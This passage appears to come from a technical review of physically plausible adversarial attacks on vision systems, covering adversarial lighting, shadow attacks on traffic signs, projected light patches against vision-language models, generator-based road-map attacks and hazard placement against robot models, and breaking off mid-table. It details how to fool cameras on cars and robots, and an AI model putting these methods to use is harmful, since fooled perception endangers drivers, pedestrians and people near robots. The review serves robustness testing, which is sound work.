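
Physical limits on lighting must also keep shading and shadows consistent with the sun's direction across the whole scene. The sunlight reaching a surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the sun's direction and the surface's perpendicular, so the same sun lights a roof and a wall differently. Shadows on level ground all point away from the sun, and each shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation.

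### Light as a function of direction

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built much of this consistency into a renderer. They treat light as coming from far away, so it depends only on direction. The colour of a surface point is

R = ρ ∫ u(ω) max(ω·n, 0) dω

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, n is its perpendicular, and u(ω) is the light arriving from direction ω. Changing u changes every surface of the object together, and two patches that face the same way always receive the same light.

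The lighting u is a sum of 49 spherical harmonics, smooth patterns on a sphere that can be added together to describe light, much as sine waves can for sound. With three colour channels, the attack has 147 numbers to search over. The patterns are too coarse to describe sharply patterned light, which rules out the fine noise of a pixel attack. In one set of tests, each number could change by at most 0.1. In a parallel attack on shape, each surface point could move by at most 0.002 along each axis.

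Adversarial lights made the image classifier ResNet-101 label a T-shirt as a miniskirt and a street sign as a water tower. Lights computed from five views of an object also worked from new angles, fooling the classifier on 64.2% of a larger set of views, compared with 3.6% for adversarial shapes.

The limit of 0.1 only partly enforces physical plausibility. The sum can still be negative in some directions, which is impossible for real light. The limit also treats the colour channels independently, so it allows green light from the left and purple from the right, which is plausible in a nightclub but not on a road at noon. The renderer omits cast shadows because it ignores objects that block light.

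For outdoor scenes, Liu, Tao and colleagues replaced the 147 numbers with three: the sun's height, its compass direction and the haziness of the air. A model of the daytime sky, fitted to atmospheric data, then calculates the colour and brightness of the light from every direction. This constrains sun height and colour jointly, so the search cannot produce an impossible combination of the two. The team still found adversarial lighting, but having so few parameters made this harder.

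They also tested whether training on rendered lighting helps a classifier recognise real photographs. They projected varied lighting patterns onto oranges in a laboratory and took 500 pictures. A classifier with ordinary training recognised 4.6% of them. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to its training raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. The test covered only oranges, but the result suggests that the simplified renderer reproduces some of the effects of real light.

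### A limit measured from real shadows

Limits on shadows can come from photographs. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured 400 images with real shadows and found that lightness inside the shadow averaged 43% of lightness outside it, while the two colour channels averaged 99% and 90% of their values outside. The paper's attack on traffic signs therefore darkens a triangle to 43% without changing its colour. The attack ignores the 10% drop in the second colour channel, which is probably caused by blue light from the sky.

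With this limit, the attack fooled a classifier of US signs on 98.2% of images and a classifier of German signs on 90.5%. With a weak shadow that kept 70% of the lightness, the success rates dropped to 72.7% and 66.7%. Because shadow depth varies with the light, the surface and the camera, Zhong and colleagues also measure it on the actual sign before a physical trial. In an outdoor trial, the classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames of a video taken as the camera approached.

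In a simulation that calculated the sun's position from the time, latitude and longitude, the shadow attack worked for between dozens of seconds and several minutes before the shadow moved. Such a shadow is physically possible, but a car would rarely encounter it by chance.

Two other studies are about traffic signs. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulates sunlight, headlights and flashlights. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines shadows with patches of light and simulated obstructions.

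### The Illumination Transformation Attack

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, relight ordinary photographs, without a 3D model of the scene. Their Illumination Transformation Attack describes each light by a position (x, y) in the image, an intensity I and a radius r. The light at an image point z is

F(z) = I · exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2r²)

This Gaussian falloff leaves 61% of the peak at distance r and about 1% at 3r. The lights' contributions add up, and IC-Light, a diffusion model that relights photographs, renders the scene to match the total.

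Each photograph gets three lights, placed anywhere in the frame, with intensity from 0.5 to 1.0 and radius from 10 to 50. A gradient-free search (CMA-ES, as in AdvDreamer) looks for the lights that most reduce the model's confidence in the true label, subject to two penalties. The first is LPIPS, a perceptual distance from the original photograph, and is meant to prevent over- and underexposure. The second applies when two lights are less than 50 apart, to keep them from merging.

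Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe the results as physically plausible because IC-Light has learned how light behaves. This claim has some basis, since according to Yang and colleagues, IC-Light was trained to follow the rule that a scene under two lamps looks like the sum of the same scene under each lamp alone. But the training makes the model tend to follow this rule without guaranteeing that it will, and the limits on the search do little to strengthen that tendency.

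The main problem is that the lights have a position in the image but no distance from the camera. A circle with a radius of 50 pixels could be a reading lamp's glow on a nearby book or a floodlight on a distant building. A circle that straddles the edge of a parked car brightens the car and the wall 20 metres behind it equally. The parameters also don't specify whether a lamp is in front of an object or behind it, so IC-Light has to infer which side to light and where the shadow falls.

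The falloff is also wrong for a simple lamp. On a flat floor, the light from a small bare bulb at height h falls off with horizontal distance d as (1 + d²/h²)^(−3/2). If the bulb is one metre up, 9% of the peak remains two metres from the point beneath it. A Gaussian matched to the same bulb near the centre leaves 0.2%. This error matters less than the missing depth, since IC-Light decides the final brightness, but it means r does not correspond to any property of a real lamp.

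Keeping an edited image close to the original photograph does not replace these missing constraints. Switching on the ceiling light in a dark room is an ordinary change that alters almost every pixel, while a small shadow pointing towards the sun is impossible but barely changes the image. The spacing rule has a similar weakness, because a distant car's headlights break it and two lamps floating in the sky satisfy it. As written, the rule also counts differences in intensity and radius as distance, so two lights at the same point with radii of 10 and 50 are treated as 40 apart.

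The attack also scored poorly on realism. GPT-4o rated the images on a four-point scale for naturalness, physical consistency and signs of tampering. The original photographs averaged 3.65. For images that targeted OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the attack scored 2.11, the same as the shadow attack and lower than the natural-light attack, which scored 2.32. These ratings are an imperfect measure, since Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings only roughly matched people's, and matched especially poorly for two of the three diffusion-based attacks they tested.

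OpenCLIP's accuracy on 300 photographs fell from 97% to 71% under random lights within the ranges, and to 46% under optimised lights. About half of the drop therefore occurred without optimisation. As with AdvDreamer, some of the drop may come from image damage. Running the photographs through IC-Light with their original lighting would reveal this.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also found that two lights fooled the model more often than three. This can happen without a failed search, because the minimum intensity of 0.5 means that the third light can never be switched off, so the three-light set doesn't contain the two-light set. Lowering the minimum to zero would fix this and be more realistic.

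### When the search edits the light itself

Yang and colleagues also use IC-Light, but describe the lighting as a smooth blend between two colours in a given direction. They use GPT-4o to get starting values for the colours and direction from the photograph, though random starting colours gave nearly the same results. The search first adjusts these parameters and then edits the pixels of the lighting image directly.

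That second step causes most of the attack's effect. The test used CIDEr, which scores a caption by its overlap with captions that people wrote. BLIP-2 scored 1.330 on the original photographs and 1.136 when the search could change only the lighting parameters. Editing the lighting image alone lowered the score to 0.868, and both steps together lowered it to 0.811. Once the search can edit individual pixels of the lighting image, that image need not correspond to any arrangement of lamps. Restricting the search to the parameters removed more than half of the attack's strength.

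### A coloured patch of light

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, leave the scene's lighting as it is and add one coloured triangle of light. Nine parameters describe the triangle: two for the centre of a circle, one for the circle's radius, three for the colour, and three for the angles that place the triangle's corners on the circle. The radius ranges from 10 pixels to 0.2 of the image's shorter side, so the largest triangle covers about 5% of a square image.

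In the digital tests, the patch is half transparent and can be any combination of red, green and blue. If the transparency is ordinary blending, light could not produce some of these patches. Blending a white wall equally with pure blue removes half of the wall's red and green, but a lamp can only add light. The triangle also stays flat and unbroken in the image, while one projected by a real beam would bend or split at the edge of a table.

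The physical trials use a more realistic set of colours. Zhao and colleagues measured the colour of the available material through the target camera and started the search there instead of at a random colour. This limit is based on reach, and it is a good one because it accounts for both the material and the camera. It would be stricter if the colour also had to stay fixed during the search.

Zhao and colleagues chose the size cap by comparing three values. At 0.1 the patch had little effect, at 0.2 it was much stronger, and at 0.3 it was stronger still but began to look like something blocking the view. Similarly, few attacks succeeded below 30% opacity, many more did at 50%, and raising it to 70% added little. The size cap is thus a compromise between attack strength and the authors' own visual judgement, and is not tied to the properties of any lamp or to the patch's size in metres.

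### Comparing the scores

Zhao and colleagues used the same 300 photographs and 80 labels as Liu, Ruan and colleagues, so the accuracies can go side by side:

| Method | What changes | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural-light attack | Simulated sunlight, headlights or flashlights | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow attack | One darkened triangle | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
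| Illumination Transformation Attack | Three lights, with the whole scene relit | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks | One coloured triangle of light | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

This comparison does not rank the search methods, because the attacks can make different changes. Relighting a whole scene cannot produce a sharp coloured triangle, and adding a triangle cannot move the shadows, so neither feasible set contains the other. The shadow and natural-light attacks were also designed for traffic signs, not everyday photographs.

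The searches also differ. The 2026 method tries up to 10,000 candidates per image and doesn't penalise differences from the original, while the relighting attack tries up to 4,000 and does. Zhao and colleagues also tested their patch with a simpler objective that only lowered the probability of the true label. OpenCLIP's accuracy was then 44%, almost the same as under relighting, but the patch was still clearly stronger on the other three models. They give no realism scores for their images, so the table can't show how much each method reduced plausibility.

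The shadow and the coloured patch are the most similar pair, since both are triangles. The shadow can only darken the image by a measured amount, while the patch can take any colour. OpenCLIP scored 84% under the shadow and 29% under the patch. Some of that gap comes from the different searches, but it suggests that being free to choose the colour helps an attacker a lot.

In the physical trials, Zhao and colleagues projected the patches onto real objects and filmed each one for five to seven seconds with a fixed phone. The projected patches still caused errors. In the digital tests, OpenAI CLIP had been the easiest model to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but with real light, success rates were higher on EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP and lower on OpenAI CLIP. The digital scores therefore predicted poorly which model would fail under projection. For captions and questions, they show selected failures,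 such as a backpack that a model called a vase, but a failure rate can't be estimated from these examples.

The newest model attacked in these tests was LLaVA-1.6, from early 2024. Its accuracy on questions about the photographs fell from 64% to 43% under relighting and to 26% with the coloured patch. How models in use at the end of 2026 would perform is unknown.

### Limits for one street

A tester who knows where a camera will operate can set better limits than round numbers. As an example, the limits below describe what is physically possible on a residential street at latitude 45° north with four LED street lamps in view. They assume a clear or hazy sky by day and lit lamps at night.

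| Parameter | Day | Night | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | 0° to 68° | Below −6° | Latitude, date and time; −6° marks the end of civil twilight |
| Light colour | Calculated from sun elevation and haze | About 3,000 K, a warm white | Skylight model by day; lamp data sheet at night |
| Intensity | Calculated from sun elevation and haze | 70% to 100% of each lamp's rated output | Skylight model by day; data sheet at night, since makers often define an LED's lifetime by a fall to 70% |
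| Number of lamps lit | 0 | 3 or 4 | Street plan, allowing for one broken lamp |

The sun's highest elevation is 90° − 45° + 23.4° = 68.4°, at noon on the summer solstice. A three-metre sign then casts a shadow 1.2 metres long. At noon on the winter solstice, the sun reaches 21.6° and the shadow is 7.6 metres long. The sun's elevation and compass direction must come from the same date and time, because the sun is never at 68° in the east on this street.

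By day, the search can vary only the date, time and haze. Drawing a random date and time, instead of a random solar elevation, makes each elevation appear as often as it does in reality, which helps if the tester needs a failure rate. At night, the lamp posts fix the positions of the lights, so the search can vary only the output of each lamp and which one is broken. Twilight and overcast skies need their own rows, and headlights should appear only where there is a car.

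These limits require a 3D model of the street, because the renderer needs the height of the lamps and the position of any objects between them and the road. The table also leaves out lights that people bring with them. For a security test, a second table would list the lamps and colours a person could carry and where that person could stand.

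## Limiting changes of weather and road surface with image generators

The limits for that street assumed a clear or hazy sky. Rain would need many more parameters, because it changes the air, the light and every exposed surface, and each point on the road can be wet to a different degree. Stains and shadows can also need many parameters. Three corners describe a triangular shadow, but the shadow of a tree or the outline of an oil stain could take thousands of numbers, and most combinations would not look like anything that occurs on a road.

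*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) models rain with explicit parameters. Its renderer, CascadeRS, takes a dry photograph, estimates the depth of the scene and finds the ground. It then adds reflections, puddles, fog and falling streaks, in that order. One intensity setting controls the streaks, fog and puddles, which partly enforces the constraint that heavy rain comes with a wet road. A road can be wet without heavy rain, however, because it stays wet after the rain stops.

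Reflections hurt two segmentation models more than any other surface effect, and puddles lowered their scores slightly further. These two effects are also the hardest to describe with a few parameters. CascadeRS draws the outlines of puddles from random noise, whereas real water collects in low spots that a photograph barely shows. It creates reflections by mirroring the picture about a single horizontal line, the highest row that contains road or pavement. On a real wet road, the reflection of a nearby car starts at its tyres, much lower in the image. Blurring hides some of this error, but even a carefully built set of weather parameters can produce physically impossible scenes.

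### Using a generator as the constraint

An image generator offers a way to avoid writing the rules down. It turns a latent code z, a list of numbers with no individual meaning, into an image, and training on real photographs makes its images resemble them. If G is the generator and z₀ is the code of a real photograph, the search becomes:

maximise L(F(G(z₀ + δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The feasible set consists of the images G can produce near the starting photograph. If wet roads in the training data nearly always reflect the sky, G will tend to draw sky reflections on wet roads, even without an explicit rule.

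This approach began mainly with photographs of faces. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues used generators with adjustable attributes to attack a classifier that labelled faces as male or female. Its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 52% when the search could change only eyeglasses, to 35% when it could change only age, and to 14% when it could change only nose shape. With three attributes at once, accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%. However, the generator did not ensure that the correct label stayed the same. One version of the attack could add a moustache, which might change whether people would label the face male or female.

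Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found in *SemanticAdv* that the named attribute may contribute almost nothing to an attack's success. They tried to make a face-verification model accept one person as another by editing features such as hair colour. Varying only the strength of the attribute succeeded 0.08% of the time. Success rose to nearly 100% when the search could blend the generator's internal feature maps for the original and edited faces, with a separate weight for every entry. An edit described as "blonde hair" can therefore include thousands of small adjustments unrelated to hair colour.

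Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020), set a tighter limit. They changed the appearance of everyday objects to fool YOLOv3, and found that an unrestricted search often moved to codes for which the generator produced unrealistic images. So they required the code v for each part of an object to be a weighted average of codes from real objects of the same class:

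v = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

Changing one object per image within this limit still lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 81.2 to 62.4. People confirmed the label for 93% of the edited objects and 99% of real ones, but rated the edited objects much less typical. A mixture of real cows usually still looks like a cow, but often a strange one, so this limit preserved labels better than it kept objects likely.

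### How MIRAGE searches a street scene

MIRAGE, a road-mapping attack by Wang and colleagues, targets MapTR, a 2023 model that uses six cameras around a car. One version is meant to remove real road boundaries from the map, and another is meant to add boundaries that do not exist.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MagicDrive*, supplied the generator. They trained Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, further on 700 street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. The result draws all six camera views from a road layout, 3D boxes for vehicles and other objects, camera positions and a short text. MIRAGE uses it as follows:

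1. Encode each of the six photographs as a latent code z₀.
2. Add a change δ to each code, with no entry of δ larger than 0.5.
3. Mix in random noise up to a strength of 0.3, where 1 would mean starting from pure noise.
4. Run only the last 6 of the generator's 20 denoising steps, with the true road layout as an input, and decode the results into images.
5. Run MapTR on the images and adjust δ so that the map gets worse and the visible change fits a text description.

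The search runs steps 2 to 5 thirty times. It uses the same random noise each time because new noise would make the gradients unstable.

| Part of the design | What it does | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code of a real photograph | Keeps the search near a scene that occurred | Likelihood |
| True road layout as an input | Keeps lanes and boundaries in place | Label preservation |
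| Strength of 0.3 | Keeps vehicles, buildings and sky much as they were | Likelihood and label preservation |
| Text direction | Favours shadows or a wet road over warped buildings | Reach |

No part of the design enforces physical possibility, which depends entirely on what the generator learned in training.

At a higher strength, the generator redraws more of the scene, which allows larger changes but also makes the vehicles and buildings less like the originals. A lower strength allows little change of any kind. Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise and left a systematic comparison of strengths to future work. They also tried changing the text input instead of the latent code, but this tended to alter the whole scene rather than just the road.

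The road layout guides the generator but does not force it to draw every line correctly. If the generator smears a kerb until nobody could see it, failing to detect that kerb still counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues report no check that the boundaries remained visible and in the right place, so label preservation here is assumed rather than measured.

### Steering with a text direction

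The text steering relies on CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, where matching images and texts point in similar directions. If V gives the vector for an image and T the vector for a text, the steering term for an original image x and an edited image x′ is:

1 − cos(V(x′) − V(x), T(target)) + 0.5 · max(0, cos(V(x′) − V(x), T(unwanted)))

The attack objective includes a penalty with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. The penalty is lowest when the change to the image points towards a target text and not towards an unwanted text. The target text is "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface", and the unwanted text describes distorted cars, warped buildings and an unnatural sky.

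A cosine ignores vector length, so a faint shadow and a deep one can get the same score. The steering therefore affects the kind of change but not its size. The cosine also compares the change in the image with the whole target text, which includes the road as well as the wetness, so an edit that only made the picture look more like a road could score well. Subtracting the vector for "a dry road surface" from the target vector would isolate the wetness better.

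CLIP also doesn't calculate where the sun is. Wang and colleagues suggest that a defence could check whether shadows agree with the sun's position and the time of day. The same check would be just as useful inside the search, where it would rule out images with physically impossible shadows.

### How much the attack changes the map

Wang and colleagues tested each goal on 100 nuScenes scenes. For comparison, they also attacked MapTR with pixel noise and with printed-style patches beside the road. The first two rows below show the effect on MapTR's boundary detections, and the last three show the share of removed detections that returned after the defender processed the images.

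| Measure | Pixel noise | Patch | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary detections removed | 72.0% | 19.2% | 57.7% |
| Change in detections when adding false boundaries | −20% | −1% | +21% |
| Restored by JPEG compression | 54% | 66% | 19% |
| Restored by a median filter | 81% | 87% | 36% |
| Restored by diffusion purification | 80% | 84% | 33% |

MIRAGE reduced the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. A simple path planner using the resulting maps left the road in 52% of scenes, about as often as under pixel noise. The paper also reports that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned paths, but it counts any increase in a path's cost as corruption. By the same measure, the patch corrupted 95% of paths, though it removed fewer than a fifth of the boundaries.

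Steering had little effect on the removal of boundaries. The rate was 57.7% both without steering and with steering towards shadows, and 53.8% with steering towards a wet road. Detections of false boundaries increased by 20.9% without steering, 23.4% with steering towards shadows and 23.9% with steering towards a wet road. A penalty cannot make the worst case within a fixed limit any worse, so these larger increases suggest that steering helped the search find better solutions. Wang and colleagues think that MapTR detects visual cues from shadows and wet patches on the road as boundaries.

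The steered images for boundary removal also differed more from the originals than the unsteered ones did, even though both versions had the same latent limit and removed similar numbers of boundaries. Judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratios, the average squared pixel difference was about 2.5 times as large with steering.

Wang and colleagues do not report MapTR's performance on a control in which the generator re-renders the scene with δ set to zero, which makes all these rates harder to interpret. Some boundaries may disappear only because the generator redraws fine detail, a problem that also affected AdvDreamer. In a small test on three scenes, even the tightest limit, 0.08, removed 45.5% of detections, and the loosest, 1.0, removed 77.3%. The percentages in that test match whole numbers out of 22 detections, so a gap of 4.5 points between two settings is a single boundary.

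The defence results show that MIRAGE's changes are not mostly the fine noise that compression and filters remove, but they are weaker evidence that the changes look natural. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to pull it back towards natural images. It restored only a third of the boundaries that MIRAGE had removed but eliminated about three quarters of the false ones that MIRAGE had added. If those false boundaries came from ordinary shadows and wet patches, one might expect more of them to survive. However, purification also smooths away some real detail, so this is only weak evidence that the added boundaries look unnatural.

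Wang and colleagues also gave the edited images to VAD, a 2023 driving model that the search had not used. Edits meant to remove boundaries shifted VAD's planned path by 0.54 metres on average, while pixel noise and the patch each shifted it by 0.46 metres. Wang and colleagues did not attack any other mapping model, so the results may not apply to the models that cars use at the end of 2026.

### Realism and natural failures

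Wang and colleagues measured realism by asking two vision-language models whether images looked realistic, with 200 images in each category. InternVL3-8B classified 80% of MIRAGE's images as realistic, and Gemma-4-E4B classified 84% as realistic. For unedited nuScenes images, the rates were 97% and 99%. They were 52% and 28% for images with pixel noise, and 9% and 0% for images with the patch.

The judges found MIRAGE's images clearly more natural than those of the other two attacks, though whether human viewers would agree is a separate question. But the judges still rejected between a sixth and a fifth of MIRAGE's images, many more than among the originals. The paper does not report whether the rejected images caused a disproportionate share of the mapping errors. If they did, the attack would be weaker on the images that pass. The paper also states that steering improves realism, but the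 test has only one MIRAGE category, so it doesn't compare steered images with unsteered ones.

Real driving footage provides better evidence of likelihood. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unmodified nuScenes samples, although most misses were minor. Wang and colleagues then selected 150 of the worst samples, in three groups. The planner left the road in 28% of samples in the group with the highest rate. They also found missing boundaries near strong shadows in about 20 minutes of driving they recorded themselves.

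Ordinary conditions therefore cause the kind of error that MIRAGE looks for. It is less clear how often they do so, because the team chose the 150 samples for being bad, while the attack started from random scenes. The footage also does not show how often the particular shadows and wet patches that MIRAGE generates would occur. The patterns that the team re-created on a closed road shifted MapTR's output in the predicted direction, which the team calls a proof of concept.

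### What the generator leaves unconstrained

The streets a generator can produce depend on its training data. Gao and colleagues report that MagicDrive cannot generate weather that is absent from nuScenes, and that its night scenes are brighter than real ones. A search with this generator therefore can't find failures caused by weather missing from the data, even if that weather is common where the car will drive. If MIRAGE found no failures, that would not be evidence that the car is safe in such conditions. The search also ignores how often each condition appeared in training, so it treats rare and common patterns the same as long as both lie within the limit.

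Generators also make geometric mistakes. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, a 2022 analysis of images from DALL·E 2, found reflections that looked plausible but were geometrically inconsistent, and suggested that reflections were too rare in the training data. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) found that the relation between objects and their shadows differed reliably between generated and real images. Newer generators may well do better, but MagicDrive builds on a version of Stable Diffusion from the same period, and MIRAGE uses it to draw shadows and reflections.

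Another problem is that nothing forces MIRAGE's edits to agree across the six camera views. The views share one road layout, but MIRAGE changes a separate latent code for each camera. A shadow in the front view can therefore stop at the edge of the picture instead of continuing into the view beside it. Wang and colleagues argue that the search encourages agreement because all six images contribute to one map. However, the search favors whichever combination of images harms that map most, and the views in that combination may contradict each other.

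A tester could check whether the edits agree between cameras by projecting each edit onto the road and comparing the areas where two cameras overlap. A similar check across successive frames would help, because a real stain stays in the same place as the car approaches, whereas MIRAGE optimises a single moment.

Finally, the limit of 0.5 has no physical unit, and nobody can convert it into millimetres of water or the darkness of a shadow. It applies equally to each of the roughly 127,000 numbers that the six latent codes contain at the resolution of these tests. The same limit also allows different amounts of visible change. Without steering, the average squared pixel difference was more than twice as large for adding boundaries as for removing them.

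*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed limit on the latent code for a related reason, which is that such a limit has no principled equivalent in pixels. It penalises large pixel changes instead. The attack uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder but leaves out the denoising steps, the road layout and the text direction. The resulting changes are smooth but correspond to no particular weather or object, so passing an edit through part of an image generator is evidently not enough to make it semantic. Changes computed on one classifier still fooled a set of nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average.

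### Generators with more explicit controls

Newer tools give the tester more control over what changes. *SeFaR* (2026) uses a diffusion model to vary named features such as weather and lighting, then identifies the features that best explain a vision model's failures. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) combines explicit geometry and lighting with a video generator, so the user can set the weather through parameters. Spray from vehicles is still difficult for it because the water moves in complicated ways.

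In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on real footage of bad weather, and its output includes tyre splashes and moving windscreen wipers. They point out that conditioning only on geometry, such as a road layout or a depth map, omits the colours and textures of the original scene and leaves no place for new shapes such as piled-up snow. Their generator therefore takes the whole original video as input.

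They also penalized the generator directly for changing the scene. A segmentation model outlines the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles before and after editing, and the generator's reward increases with the overlap between the two sets of outlines. This addresses label preservation more directly than MIRAGE does because it checks the finished video, not only the generator's input.

However, Ning and colleagues could not apply this reward to changes of weather. Rain and snow hide lane markings and distant cars, so the outlines would differ even if the generator had preserved everything. They computed the reward on videos whose weather stayed roughly the same, and relied on the generator to preserve the scene equally well when the weather changed. Anyone using such a generator for testing would still have to check the rainy and snowy videos.

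## Setting limits on object placement and traffic

Generators that change the weather are meant to leave every object where it was. Generators that move or add objects need a different kind of limit, because whether a position is plausible depends mostly on what else is in the scene. A plate can stand on a table 75 cm high or on a shelf at 1.5 metres, but a height range that covers both would also allow the plate to float between them. A list of allowed heights would not be enough either, since a pan may already be where the plate would go.

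The number of relations between objects also grows faster than the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, any of which might overlap. Moving one object can make another's position impossible, as when someone removes the tray under a row of glasses. Limits on placement are therefore mostly joint constraints, which apply to several objects at once. Testers usually write them as relations, such as "the cup is on the table", and a program computes the coordinates.

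### Hard rules and statistical rules

Some relations between objects follow from physics. Two solid objects can't occupy the same space, something has to hold each object up, and an object at rest must stay put under gravity. A program can treat these as hard rules and discard or repair any scene that breaks one.

Other relations reflect how people usually place objects. Plates are seldom on the floor, for example, but a home with a dog often has one there. A hard rule against this would exclude real scenes, so it is better to give each relation a probability that depends on the place. The soft rules in the Scenic language make this possible. A tester could estimate these probabilities by counting how often each kind of object rests on each kind of surface in 3D scans of real rooms.

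Hard rules still need a tolerance, because physics engines let resting objects sink into each other slightly. The right tolerance depends on how thick the objects are. Ten millimetres of overlap between two saucepans is hard to see, but a knife blade is only about 2 mm thick, so a 10 mm tolerance could allow it to lie entirely inside a chopping board.

### How RedVLA checks a layout

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. In simulated household scenes, it adds or moves one object to create a hazard and keeps the instruction the same. An attack succeeds if the robot then does something unsafe, such as picking up a knife instead of a bowl or knocking over a bottle.

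The starting layouts come from a program that works as follows:

1. Draw positions and orientations for all objects that satisfy the declared relations, such as "on" and "in".
2. Move the objects that define the task far outside the scene, and run the physics simulation for 200 steps so that the rest can settle.
3. Reject the layout if any remaining object has fallen more than 5 cm below the workspace, or if two objects overlap by more than 10 mm.
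4. Put the task objects back one after another, each relative to where the main one has come to rest, and let the scene settle again.
5. Accept the layout only if the main object has kept its orientation and its height to within 2 cm, the others are within 2.5 cm of their intended places relative to it, no overlap exceeds 5 mm and no contact force exceeds 50 newtons.

Step 4 keeps objects from missing their supports, a common problem when everything settles at once. For example, a bowl could slide a few centimetres while the object meant to sit in it landed where the bowl had been. The force limit in step 5 helps because a very large force often means the physics engine is pushing apart two objects that started out overlapping.

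If a layout fails a check, the program returns to step 1, making at most 50 attempts per scene. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of layouts passes, so it is unclear how much the checks narrow the set of scenes.

Human annotators then choose a hazardous object that suits the scene, such as a knife in a kitchen, and place it near the path the robot's gripper normally takes. They also confirm that the robot could still complete the task safely. A search moves the object horizontally towards the gripper's path in steps of 1 cm, for up to ten rounds. If a step makes objects overlap or the scene collapse, the search undoes it and tries half the distance. The procedure does not measure how often people leave such objects in such places, so whether an object suits the scene depends on the annotators' judgement.

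Across six models, the attack's success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA (2024) to 95.5% for π0.5 (2025). In a comparison with the original scenes, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 0.5% to 93.2% after the change. In about half of all runs, the robots completed the task but did something unsafe along the way, so they were not simply failing at everything.

In the 95.5% figure, an attack counts as successful if any of up to ten rounds works. When π0.5 ran once on the layouts the search found for it, it behaved unsafely 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% on the annotators' layouts before the search. For this model, repeated attempts seem to explain much more of the 95.5% than better positions do. Across all the models, the search raised the single-run rate by 10.3 points on average.

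Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on real robot arms, with a knife lying on the target object or cups standing in the arm's path. The robots behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials. This is good evidence that the failures are physically possible and that a person in the room could cause them, but weaker evidence about ordinary households. Several of the simulated scenes have a knife balanced on the rim of a bowl. That placement can satisfy every hard rule, even though people seldom leave a knife there.

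Requiring the task to stay possible is also stricter than necessary, because a safety test only needs a safe action to exist. In one group of hazards in the study, target objects move further and further out of the robot's reach. The robot may then be unable to finish the task, but it can still stop before it damages anything.

### Rules for other vehicles

In traffic, a vehicle's whole path has to be plausible, not only its starting position. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, generate driving scenes that target weaknesses they have diagnosed in a particular driving model. A language model plans each scene, and a program turns the plan into a script for the simulator BeamNG.tech. The scene must then meet three conditions:

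| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The simulator can run it | The map, vehicle models and props are supported, and every vehicle starts on a drivable surface without touching anything |
| The motion is physically possible | Speeds, turns and braking stay within what the engine, chassis and tyres allow |
| The traffic is consistent with the rules | Other vehicles keep to their lanes and direction of travel and obey signals and rights of way |

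If a scene fails, the system either repairs it or discards it and draws another. It also discards valid scenes that no longer test the diagnosed weakness. The paper by Do and colleagues doesn't report how many scenes the system repaired or discarded.

The requirement for supported assets has little to do with plausibility. If the simulator has no tractor model, the tests will contain no tractors, however common they are on the roads where the car will drive.

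The traffic rules are instead meant to ensure that any crash is the tested driver's fault. Do and colleagues' example of an unavoidable crash is a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic, yet "wrong-way driver" is also one of the five types of scene in their results. Four driving models got through 24% to 40% of these scenes at first and 81% to 93% after training on SPHINX's scenes, so most of the crashes must have been avoidable.

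Requiring other traffic to obey the rules is separate from requiring that the tested driver can avoid a crash, and the second requirement matters more. Real drivers run red lights and park illegally, and a good driving system has to cope with them. A test in which everyone else drives perfectly would leave out many of the situations that cause accidents.

### Crashes that a careful driver would avoid

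Suppose a car pulls out two metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. Every driver would crash, so a pass-or-fail test on this scene can't distinguish a good driving system from a bad one. The speed at impact could still be informative, because a better system may brake earlier. A test can only mark a response as wrong if a right one was available, so avoidability is the driving equivalent of label preservation.

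Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check this by running each crash twice. The second time, the other vehicle follows the same path, but a reference driver replaces the system under test. With C = 1 for a collision and C = 0 for none, the crash counts against the system only if:

C(system) = 1 and C(reference) = 0

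The main reference driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. The team applied the test to crashes from three existing methods and from CARS, its own generator:

| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with infeasible motion by the other vehicle |
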